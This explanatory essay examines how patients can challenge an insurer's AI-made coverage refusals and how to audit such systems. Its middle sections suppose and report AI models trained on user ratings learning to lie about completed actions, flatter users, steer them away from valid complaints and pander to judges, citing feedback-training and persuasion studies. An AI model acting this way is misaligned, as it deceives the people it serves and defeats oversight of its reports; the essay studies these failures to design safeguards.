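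Repeat players also care about the rules that will govern future cases. They can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. One-shotters have no future cases to protect, so they have strong reason to take a good offer.

Suppose a patient discovers that an insurer's model treats distances walked with a walking frame as unaided, and that the same fault led to refusals for 50 other patients who did not challenge them. If a ruling would make the insurer reopen those cases, losing could cost it $1 million on top of this patient's therapy. It would then be in the insurer's interest to approve the therapy before the hearing, and in the patient's interest to accept, because the patient needs care now. The fault would remain in the model.

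Settlements also distort the overturn rate. In the basic example, suppose the insurer settles with 40 of the 60 challengers who have good grounds. Reviewers then hear 100 cases and overturn 26 refusals, eight of which were correct, so the published rate falls from 44% to 26%. Readers would think the model had improved. Challengers with good grounds do slightly better, since 58 of the 60 now get care instead of 54.

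Such records can have large gaps. In Google's figures, 169 of 258 outside disputes that ended in the first half of 2025 finished without a decision. Users withdrew some of these, while others ended by agreement or required no action, and nobody outside Google can tell how many it would have lost.

Counting every settlement as an overturn would be better than banning settlements, because a ban would make patients wait for a decision. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, and a stroke patient should not have to wait that long to establish a precedent. When an insurer settled, it would have to state which error it conceded and check its other refusals for the same one. Insurers might settle less often under this rule, so patients would also need a quick route to a decision.

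### Fees, deposits and penalties

A fee can discourage weak challenges if patients know whether their refusal was correct, but most do not. With therapy worth $20,000, any fee between $2,000 and $18,000 would deter patients who knew their refusal was correct without deterring those who knew it was wrong. Someone who knows only that one refusal in five is wrong would put their chance of winning at 26% and expect to gain $5,200 before the fee, whether or not they had good grounds. Their decision to pay would then depend on how much money and confidence they had. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 43% of people whose insurer refused a bill after treatment were still paying off the resulting debt.

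A deposit that the patient gets back after winning works a little better. On average, a $1,000 deposit would cost a wrongly refused patient $100 and a correctly refused one $900. But the correctly refused patient would expect to gain $2,000 from the therapy, so the deposit would have to exceed about $2,200 to deter them. Patients with no savings could not pay that even if they were certain to win. The reviewer could return the deposit to anyone who had reasonable grounds, which would protect patients who lose an honest challenge but give the reviewer another question to decide in every case.

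The Digital Services Act puts most of the cost of outside review on the platform. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, a platform that loses pays the outside body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses does not have to refund the platform unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. This keeps review affordable for users. But because users can choose among the certified bodies, a body that depends on fees may have a reason to please them. An insurance scheme could avoid this by assigning each case to a reviewer at random.

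Making the insurer pay when it loses also gives it a reason to wrongly refuse fewer patients, if the payment is large enough. In the basic example, challenges reverse only 27% of wrong refusals. If the insurer only has to provide the therapy when it loses, it saves $20,000 on each of the other 73%. Wrong refusals become unprofitable only if the penalty for each overturned refusal exceeds 0.73 × $20,000 ÷ 0.27, or about $54,000. The penalty has to be larger still if more patients stay silent. A penalty of that size would push the insurer to fight or settle every serious challenge, and reviewers might hesitate to impose it, so getting more patients to challenge wrong refusals is probably the better approach.

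Article 23 of the Act, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, sets a penalty for people who misuse the complaints process. After a warning, a platform must stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, and it must assess each case individually. A patient disputing a single refusal would be unlikely to be suspended, because losing one complaint is not enough.

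Maynard's tally includes 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube reported 1.52 million. YouTube's figure may count blocked appeals about advertisements rather than people. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google said that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain, and separately listed 114,362 suspended appeals about YouTube advertisements. Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users from complaining during those six months. It also reversed its decisions in 73% of the complaints it decided, so a service can receive many unfounded complaints and still make many mistakes.

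For *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat service where volunteers handle many reports of harassment. They argue that giving users more control over the evidence could make reporting fairer and more private, but would also help malicious users, who might fake a conversation by copying someone's name and picture. Courts can deter such abuse with severe penalties, but the threat of suspension works poorly online because people can easily return under another name. Harsher penalties might also silence more victims. Earlier research they cite found that 47% of people who had experienced harassment did not report it.

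An insurer knows who its patients are, so they could not easily evade a suspension from filing complaints. This makes a mistaken suspension more harmful. A patient who has made three unfounded complaints about bills may later have a valid one about stroke therapy. And if the insurer decides which complaints are unfounded, it is again judging its own case. It would be safer for an independent reviewer to move a persistent complainant to the back of the queue, with an exception for urgent care.

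### Rewards and AI-written complaints

A reward raises *B* directly. It makes most sense when a challenge helps other people, as with the walking-frame fault, or when the sum at stake is too small to justify the effort. Suppose a complaint about a $60 blood test takes $100 worth of effort. If the insurer paid a $100 reward for every successful complaint, a patient who was sure of winning would gain $60 overall.

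The same payment attracts people hoping that a reviewer will make a mistake, especially when AI can write their complaints. If a complaint takes $1 worth of effort and has a 10% chance of wrongly succeeding, a $100 reward makes the average profit $9, before counting the refund for the test. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem when they paid for reports of security flaws. They stopped paying in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of poor reports, many written with AI.

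Even without a reward, AI makes it easier to challenge a refusal, but this helps wronged patients only if someone has time to read the challenges. Suppose AI tools lead 60% of all refused patients to challenge, producing 600 challenges, 120 of them with good grounds. If the insurer hires enough reviewers, they correct 108 wrong refusals, twice as many as in the basic example. If the reviewers can still handle only 140 cases and choose them at random, they will see about 28 with good grounds and correct 25, about half as many as in the basic example.

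Rejecting complaints because AI wrote them would hurt patients who cannot write well themselves. Long or polished complaints already have little advantage because each complaint must name a specific error. The insurer should have to fund more reviewers as challenges increase. A reward could go only to the first person who identifies an error affecting other patients, since repeated complaints about the same error add little. Even this limited reward gives patients a reason to withhold what they find or report it too hastily, so it should be modest.

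### Automatic review and group complaints

If the insurer reviewed every refusal, patients would not have to decide whether to challenge. Reviewers as accurate as before would overturn 180 of the 200 wrong refusals and 80 of the 800 correct ones. Compared with the basic example, 126 more patients would get care they should have, and 72 more would get care they should not. This would reduce the total harm from wrong decisions if wrongly withholding therapy does four times as much harm as wrongly paying for it. But the insurer would need about seven times as many reviews, and the reviewers would miss facts that only the patient knows. If they caught half of the wrong refusals instead of 90%, they would correct 100. The insurer could recover some of this information by inviting, but not requiring, each patient to comment.

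In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In the marketplace, where patients must request outside review and not all refusals qualify, only about 4% of rejected appeals went that far in 2024. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully because they expect automatic outside review, which may help explain why they overturn more refusals. But the plans also differ in their patients and services, so comparing them cannot show whether automatic review causes the difference. Automatic review after a rejected appeal also does not reach the nearly nine in ten refusals that nobody appeals.

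Group complaints work best when many people suffer the same small loss. If 1,000 patients are each owed $60 for a blood test, a joint complaint that costs $20,000 is worth bringing if it has more than a one-in-three chance of recovering the full $60,000. Galanter thought organising people who rarely bring claims ("one-shotters") into groups could give them some of the advantages of those who bring many ("repeat players"). A stroke charity, for instance, could refuse a settlement that helped one patient but left the faulty rule in place.

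Organisations already do something similar online. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes from organisations and individuals about harmful content that platforms had left up, most often hate speech. It overturned the platform's decision in 63% of those it reviewed, compared with 52% when users wanted their own content restored. Organisations may be good at choosing strong cases, so the difference does not show that platforms err more often by leaving content up.

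A group's leaders may also want things its members do not, such as publicity or a quick payment for the organisation. A joint case suits questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether the policy counts walking with a frame, rather than whether a particular patient needs therapy. The charity could therefore challenge the rule, while patients remained free to bring their own cases about need without waiting for the result. If the charity won, the insurer would have to correct the rule and reconsider every refusal that depended on it, including those of patients who never complained.

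## Preventing manipulation of and by the challenger

A charity that challenges a rule for hundreds of patients is hard to talk out of its complaint, but a single patient discussing a refusal with the insurer's chatbot is much easier to persuade. The chatbot may learn to talk patients out of complaints without anyone at the insurer intending it.

Suppose a model handles the first conversation with every challenger, and the insurer trains it on the ratings patients give when the conversation ends. Overturning a wrong refusal would earn a high rating, but so might responses that leave the refusal in place. The model could praise the patient for coping so well, or say that most people recover without therapy. It could falsely claim to have corrected the walking distance in the file. It could also warn that appeals are exhausting and usually fail, so that the patient is relieved to drop the complaint.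 If these patients give the same five stars as one who gets the therapy, training will reward these responses as much as overturning the refusal.

### What models learn from satisfied users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with some safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt whether to travel. A patient is in a similar position because they cannot see whether the insurer's system has corrected their file.

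In another setting, users asked for advice about temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. So few users can be enough because the model can treat them differently. Let *g* be the rating the model gains by manipulating a susceptible user, and *l* the rating it loses by trying the same thing on anyone else. If it has to treat everyone alike, manipulation raises its average rating only when 0.02*g* > 0.98*l*, so *g* must be more than 49 times *l*. If it can tell the two groups apart, manipulating only the susceptible users raises its average rating whenever *g* is above zero. A patient who writes "I don't want to be any trouble" gives the model a clue that they may be susceptible.

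The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and never detected it when only 2% of users were susceptible.

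Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour and used models that are tiny by current standards. The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it has that effect in practice.

A milder case reached real users the following year. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about their role than an experiment would be.

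The update's automated evaluations looked good, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. An insurer that judged its complaints chatbot by patient satisfaction would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

Developers have continued to use ratings since then, in some cases more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in public use, explains why its developers built models to predict users' ratings but did not train directly on the predictions. Users often gave a thumbs-up while saying thanks and goodbye at the end of a conversation, so the predictors favoured flattery. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. The second bias would be especially harmful in an appeal, where the most useful reply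 may be to ask whether the patient was using a walking frame.

### What ratings reveal about harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases of even the most common type, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

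When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, the ratings fell only for some kinds of harm. Conversations in which users had acted on the advice, often with signs of regret, scored well below average, but those in which users had adopted a false belief still scored above average. A patient who sends a withdrawal letter and regrets it may therefore give a bad rating, while one who wrongly comes to believe that they never needed therapy may remain satisfied.

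These observations come from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) directly compares flattering and less flattering advice about personal conflicts. People who received the flattering advice rated its quality 0.38 points higher and trusted the model more. They were also 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship.

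Training on ratings could therefore lead the insurer's chatbot to send patients away satisfied, and could strengthen the tendency of patients' own chatbots to encourage hopeless cases.

### Waiting for the consequences

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), chatbots advised customers choosing among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. During training, another model played the customer and rated the advice. It rated some chatbots as soon as the conversation ended, and others only after learning whether the chosen product had the feature the customer needed. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

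The researchers then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 people. At the end of the conversation, their average ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product, and the rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

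An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and a chatbot can change that expectation just by talking, though it cannot change whether a television has the promised resolution. But participants who bought nothing received no further information, and a patient who drops a complaint likewise never learns whether a reviewer would have overturned the refusal. The patient's rating six months later may therefore be as misleading as the first. To make the later rating informative, somebody would have to finish reviewing some of the dropped complaints and tell the patients the results.

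A delayed verdict is most useful when the consequence appears soon, the patient can see it, and it clearly follows from what the model did. A false promise to correct the file meets all these conditions, because the patient can ask for a copy a week later. It is much harder to judge in hindsight whether the patient needed therapy. Some people recover movement after a stroke without therapy and others improve little with it, so a poor recovery does not prove that the refusal was wrong.

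By the time the answer is clear, the therapy may also do less good. A late rating can still improve the model for future patients, but this patient needs a decision now. The insurer should therefore decide the challenge immediately and delay only the rating it uses for training.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead of waiting for them. They argue that even an imperfect simulation helps, provided that its results do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An insurer could meet that condition with a simulation that is too optimistic about how patients manage without therapy. Such a simulation would reward the chatbot for talking patients out of good complaints, so an independent body should supply the simulation.

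### How easily a model can change someone's mind

Two large experiments from 2026 suggest that models can be very persuasive even when people know they are talking to a model or have been warned that it will promote something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so choosing at random would yield a sponsored book 20% of the time.

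| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

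The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. A notice that the chatbot works for the insurer may therefore protect patients very little. But a patient who badly wants to keep a course of therapy has far more at stake than someone choosing a book, and may be harder to persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. Each tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters on a 100-point scale. After being coached with the help of the model that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

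The advantage disappeared when the model had to write replies of about 50 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. An insurer could easily impose the same limits on any model that discusses a refusal with a patient. But the conversation would still be uneven, because the limited model was as persuasive as a coached champion.

The insurer also has the patient's file, which its model might use to tailor its arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments with 76,977 people, in which giving models personal information added only 0.43 points to their effect on political opinions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

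Results from other sources are less consistent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion from an earlier experiment led by Salvi. That experiment compared human debaters with a model that had personal information, so the figure combines the effects of the information and of using a model. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

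A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of patients by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be only 0.4 points. The political experiments used information such as age, party and existing opinions, whereas a medical file contains facts about the decision itself, so a model could mention the one good walking test and leave out the three bad ones.

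Familiarity may matter more than tailoring. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model every day for five days. How close participants felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on whether it used their personal information. So if an insurer's chatbot has spent weeks helping a patient with exercises, a different system should discuss the refusal with the patient.

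### Arguments tailored to the judge

A model may also adapt its position to the person deciding the case. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the researchers identified four models' views on 145 moral and other contested questions by asking each question several times and in different words. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge.

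Yet models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. This does not show that pandering fails, because the actual judge was another model, which was told to be objective and did not hold the views in the description. The judge may also have shared the debaters' views. It usually chose the same answer to a question whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its own beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. When a different model compared single arguments without knowing what their writers believed, it preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs.

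In an insurance appeal, neither side can switch positions, but both can choose arguments to suit the reviewer. An insurer that takes part in many appeals might learn that one reviewer trusts walking tests and another dislikes long stays in rehabilitation. The review office could assign reviewers at random and keep their names from both sides until the written arguments are in. It should also collect both sides' arguments at the same time, because when the debaters in this experiment took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

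### When the challenger misleads the judge

Patients can manipulate the process too. The simplest way is to submit only the records that help their case, such as a walking test from a bad week without the better result from the week after. Courts partly address this problem with the rule of completeness. Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. A review office could go further and ask each patient for permission to get every relevant test directly from the clinic.

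Obtaining records directly also makes forgery harder. A patient with an image generator can produce a convincing letter from a doctor, but cannot easily place it in the clinic's own system. American courts apply a fairly lenient test of authenticity. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item is what the party says it is, such as testimony from someone who knows where it came from. The other side can still argue that the item is fake.

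Rule 902 lets courts accept some records without a live witness, including business records with a certificate from the person who keeps them. It also covers electronic copies that a qualified person has verified, usually by comparing hash values, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone edits the file. Identical hash values show that the copy matches the original, but the original may still be false. The insurer's logs need this protection as much as the patient's records do, because the insurer could alter a log after a complaint arrives.

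A flag from forgery-detection software should only prompt further checks. Suppose 1,000 patients each submit a document with their challenge, and 20 of the documents are forged. A detector that catches 90% of forgeries but also flags 5% of genuine documents would flag 18 forgers and 49 honest patients, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. A call to the clinic could clear most of the honest patients.

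Checking also reduces the need for harsh penalties because, as with the insurer, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls as detection improves. For a forged letter that would win therapy worth $20,000, the penalty must be $180,000 if the reviewer catches one forgery in ten, but only about $2,200 if the reviewer catches nine in ten. Few patients could pay the larger sum, and the threat of it might frighten honest ones away.

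Courts can punish dishonesty severely. In American federal law, deliberately lying under oath about something material can lead to five years in prison. In England and Wales, section 57 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 requires a court to dismiss an entire injury claim, including any genuine part, if the claimant was fundamentally dishonest, unless dismissal would cause substantial injustice.

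The UK Supreme Court was more lenient about one kind of lie in *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016). The owners of a flooded ship had a valid insurance claim but lied to the insurers about why the crew had ignored an alarm. The court held that they could still recover their loss, because the lie made no difference to whether the policy covered it.

That approach suits health insurance better. If a therapy is covered only for patients who cannot walk 100 metres, a patient who can walk 20 metres but claims only five has lied but still qualifies. Refusing the therapy as a punishment would create another wrong refusal. The reviewer could instead give less weight to anything else that rests only on the patient's word. Penalties should apply only to deliberate falsehoods about facts that matter, since a stroke can damage memory and a patient may have signed a letter without noticing that a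 chatbot had invented a detail.

Appeals to sympathy are harder to deal with because they are often true. A patient may explain that they live alone or have to care for a disabled child. These facts may show how urgent the case is, but usually not whether the policy covers the therapy. Rule 403 lets American judges exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A review office could let patients say everything they want. One person would use the full account to decide which cases come first, and another would decide the claim after seeing only the relevant facts. The separation could not be complete, because an account of pain is both evidence and a reason for sympathy.

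Either side may also submit text meant to manipulate a model acting as judge, so the review office should test for this and have a person check suspicious verdicts.

### Protecting the conversation with the patient

The most important safeguard is to use one model to explain the refusal and another to defend it. The first would tell the patient the reasons for the refusal and how to challenge it. The second would argue for the refusal only in front of the judge, where the patient's advocate could answer. The book experiment gives some support for this, since the chatbot that described sponsored books neutrally had little more effect than a search page. Explanations also need safeguards because people may not recognise them as advocacy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which misleading explanations could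 be more persuasive than accurate ones. Separating the models would achieve little, however, if the insurer trained both to reduce appeals.

A cooling-off period would let patients change their minds after agreeing to withdraw a complaint. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. If a chatbot talked 30 patients out of good complaints and the effect faded at a similar rate, about 18 might want to resume a month later and 12 would not. This estimate is rough because an opinion about policy differs from a decision about one's own care. A month is also a long time for someone recovering from a stroke.

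Telling people they have been influenced may not undo the effect. At the end of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let participants exchange their choice for $1. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points among those whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. An insurance scheme should therefore not rely on patients to restart complaints they have withdrawn. The review could continue during the cooling-off period and stop only if the patient confirmed the withdrawal after speaking to an independent advocate.

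The advocate or review office should also be able to see a record of what the model said and did. The model might promise in the transcript to correct the file, but only a log of its actions would show whether it had tried. To stop anyone from changing the record later, the insurer could send a copy to the review office as soon as each conversation ends. Many patients would not want strangers to read about their health, so the office could ask for consent or begin with automated summaries, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations.

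An open record is most effective against outright lies. In the booking experiment, a filter that stopped the lies led to subtler steering, which is harder to recognise in any single transcript. Reviewers would have to compare the advice given to different patients in similar cases, and they would need a large enough sample. If the model manipulated 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of containing no examples, while a sample of about 150 would reduce that chance to 5%.

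Finally, the insurer should not reward a model or a member of staff when a patient withdraws a complaint. It should not count withdrawals as failures either, because an honest explanation will sometimes convince a patient that the refusal was correct, and a model penalised for every withdrawal would learn to encourage hopeless challenges. The model's reward should depend on whether someone who has seen the whole file judges its explanation accurate and complete, regardless of whether the patient continues.

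The same rule must also apply when the insurer chooses between versions of a model. The insurer saves $20,000 each time a wrongly refused patient gives up. If it tests two versions and keeps the one that closes more complaints, it will be selecting for persuasion, even if neither version ever received a reward for persuading patients.

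## Turning challenges into training data and testing the scheme

An insurer that picks between versions of its model already lets past disputes shape future decisions. It could go further and train the model on reviewers' verdicts. When a reviewer overturns a refusal, that patient gets therapy, but the model doesn't change and will probably refuse the next similar patient.

The insurer could add the case to the training data with the label "approve", but whether this helps depends on why the refusal was wrong. Suppose the file recorded that the patient could walk 200 metres unaided when the true figure was 20. Training on the original file with the new label would teach the model that people who can walk 200 metres should get therapy. The example should contain the corrected file, but the model may already decide that version correctly, in which case the example adds nothing. The insurer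 needs to fix whatever put the wrong number in the file.

A reversal makes a good training example mainly when the model misapplied a sound rule to an accurate and complete file. If the insurer gave the model a wrong rule, the insurer should change the rule, which corrects every affected case at once. If the patient won by producing a hospital letter the model never saw, the insurer should start asking for such letters.

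Reviewers therefore have to record the reason for each reversal. Auditors of American unemployment insurance already do something similar. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, they reconstruct each sampled claim. When they find a wrongful denial, they identify its cause, who was responsible, and what the claimant, the agency and employers did beforehand.

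### Why disputed cases give the wrong error rate

In the basic example, 140 of the 1,000 refused patients brought challenges, and reviewers overturned 62 refusals. An insurer that looked only at disputed cases would conclude that 44% of its refusals were wrong. One that treated unchallenged refusals as correct would count 62 errors in 1,000 refusals, or 6.2%. The true figure is 20%. Data from ten times as many patients behaving the same way would produce the same two wrong estimates.

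Statisticians call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!*, a 2022 paper on fair decision making, gives the example of a university that learns what grades a student gets only if it admits the student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants misstated a model's accuracy for all applicants. In the insurance case, the patients' decisions also determine which errors come to light.

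A random audit, which is a full review of outputs picked by chance, can estimate how many errors went undisputed. Suppose the insurer audits 100 of the 860 refusals that nobody disputed. Since 140 of the 860 are wrong, the audit should find about 16 errors. Applying that rate to all 860 gives about 140 errors, and adding the 62 reversals brings the estimated total to about 202. This is slightly above the true total of 200 because reviewers overturned eight correct refusals and upheld six wrong ones.

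With a sample of only 100, chance alone could easily put the estimated total between about 145 and 260. Auditing 400 refusals would narrow the range to roughly 180 to 225. The auditors also have to be more accurate than the appeal reviewers. If they caught 90% of wrong refusals but also marked 10% of correct ones as wrong, they would report about 23 errors in the sample of 100, and the estimated total would rise to about 260. An insurer that knew its auditors' error rates could correct for this. Otherwise, it should spend more time on each audited file than on an ordinary appeal.

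The US Department of Labor requires states to run audits like this. They must draw weekly random samples of unemployment claims, including denied ones, for independent state investigators to check. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights group NELP, explains that the audits of denials are meant to find system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) sampled 250 prior authorization requests that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, including some for stays in rehabilitation facilities. That share is far below the 80.7% of appeals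 that succeeded in 2024, even allowing for the different years.

### Weighting cases by their chance of a challenge

Audits cost money, so an insurer might try to correct the challenge data by calculation. The usual method weights each case by one divided by its chance of appearing in the data. Suppose that of 1,000 refused patients, 500 live with a relative and 500 live alone. Among those living with a relative, 24% challenge the refusal, and it was wrong for 10%. Among those living alone, only 4% challenge, and the refusal was wrong for 30%. Suppose also that within each group, wronged patients are no more likely to challenge than anyone else.

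The insurer would receive 140 challenges, of which 18 would have good grounds, 12 from patients with a relative at home and six from patients living alone. Without weighting, this gives an error rate of 13%. But each challenge from a patient with a relative stands for about four patients, and each one from a patient living alone stands for 25. With those weights, the 12 count as 50 and the six count as 150, which gives the correct total of 200.

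The method works here because the insurer can see what makes people challenge. In the basic example, by contrast, wronged patients challenge three times as often as others, partly because they know things that are missing from their files. If the insurer gives every challenge the same weight, it gets 44% again. It could give wronged patients a different weight only if it already knew who they were.

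Small chances of challenging also make the estimate unreliable. If two more of the patients living alone happened to have good grounds, the estimate would rise by 50. If the insurer thought their chance of challenging was 2% when it was really 4%, it would count 300 errors among them, twice the true number. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes both problems in systems that recommend products. Weighting cannot correct for patients who never challenge, such as those who cannot communicate, because the data contain none of them.

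In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data record everything relevant. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. That would be risky for the insurer if the experts were its own doctors, who may consistently make the same mistake.

A random audit is a kind of weighting in which the insurer sets each refusal's chance of selection. Each refusal in the sample of 100 stands for exactly 8.6 undisputed refusals. The insurer can also audit some patients more heavily, such as those who have lost their speech, and adjust the weights to match, but every refusal must have some chance of selection. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) imposes a similar condition on systems that learn from their own decisions. These systems must sometimes decide at random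 so that everyone has some chance of a favourable decision.

Chatbot developers face the same question when they learn from what users do. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it too. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts, whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act. They hid many of the ratings in three collections of rated answers to imitate silent users, then trained models to predict the true ratings. The table shows the share of the variation in those ratings that each method explained.

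| How the method treats silence | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| As dislike, with cases weighted by their chance of a response | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| As possible approval, with a separate estimate for each case | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Weighting alone did little because it still counted silent users as dissatisfied. The best method is unbiased only if it correctly estimates who stayed silent and why. Suppose reviewers overturn 6% of the refusals given to one kind of patient. That could mean that 6% were wrong and everyone affected complained, or that 60% were wrong and one in ten of those affected complained. The reversal rate is the same in both cases, but a small audit can tell them apart.

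Wang and colleagues also assume that a copy always means approval. A challenge is a much less reliable sign of an error, since 80 of the 140 challengers had no good grounds. An insurer using this method should count reversals instead, because 54 of the 62 were right.

### What a model learns when only refused patients complain

All the disputes in these examples come from patients the model refused. A patient who gets therapy they do not need has no reason to object. If the insurer penalised the model for each reversal and gave it no other feedback, training would push the model towards approving every request, because doing so would avoid every penalty.

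Adding the refusals that reviewers upheld only partly fixes the problem. Because wrongly refused patients are three times as likely to challenge as correctly refused ones, the odds that a refusal was wrong are three times as high among disputed refusals as among all refusals. For a patient whose true chance of needing therapy is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a model trained on disputes would estimate odds of 1 to 3, a chance of 25%. If the insurer pays whenever the chance exceeds 20%, the model will approve a patient it should refuse.

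If the model approved all 1,000 patients, the insurer would spend $4 million on therapy for the 200 who should have it and $16 million on the 800 who should not. That $16 million would add $160 to the premium of each of 100,000 policyholders, who would have no decision to challenge. Other patients who need the same therapists would wait longer, and some of the 800 would do exercises for weeks without benefit.

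The solution is to audit approvals as well, as the unemployment programme does by sampling both paid and denied claims. The same auditors should apply the same standard to both, because an insurer has a financial reason to look harder for wrong approvals than for wrong denials. The insurer should also keep some audited cases out of training so that it has reliable cases for testing the new version.

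### Debate as a source of rewards

Audits produce a limited number of trustworthy labels. Debate training is for cases where such labels are scarce and a judge's verdict has to serve as the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had found no significant improvement.

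In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also stops a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge, both with and without a critic. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards from the answer key.

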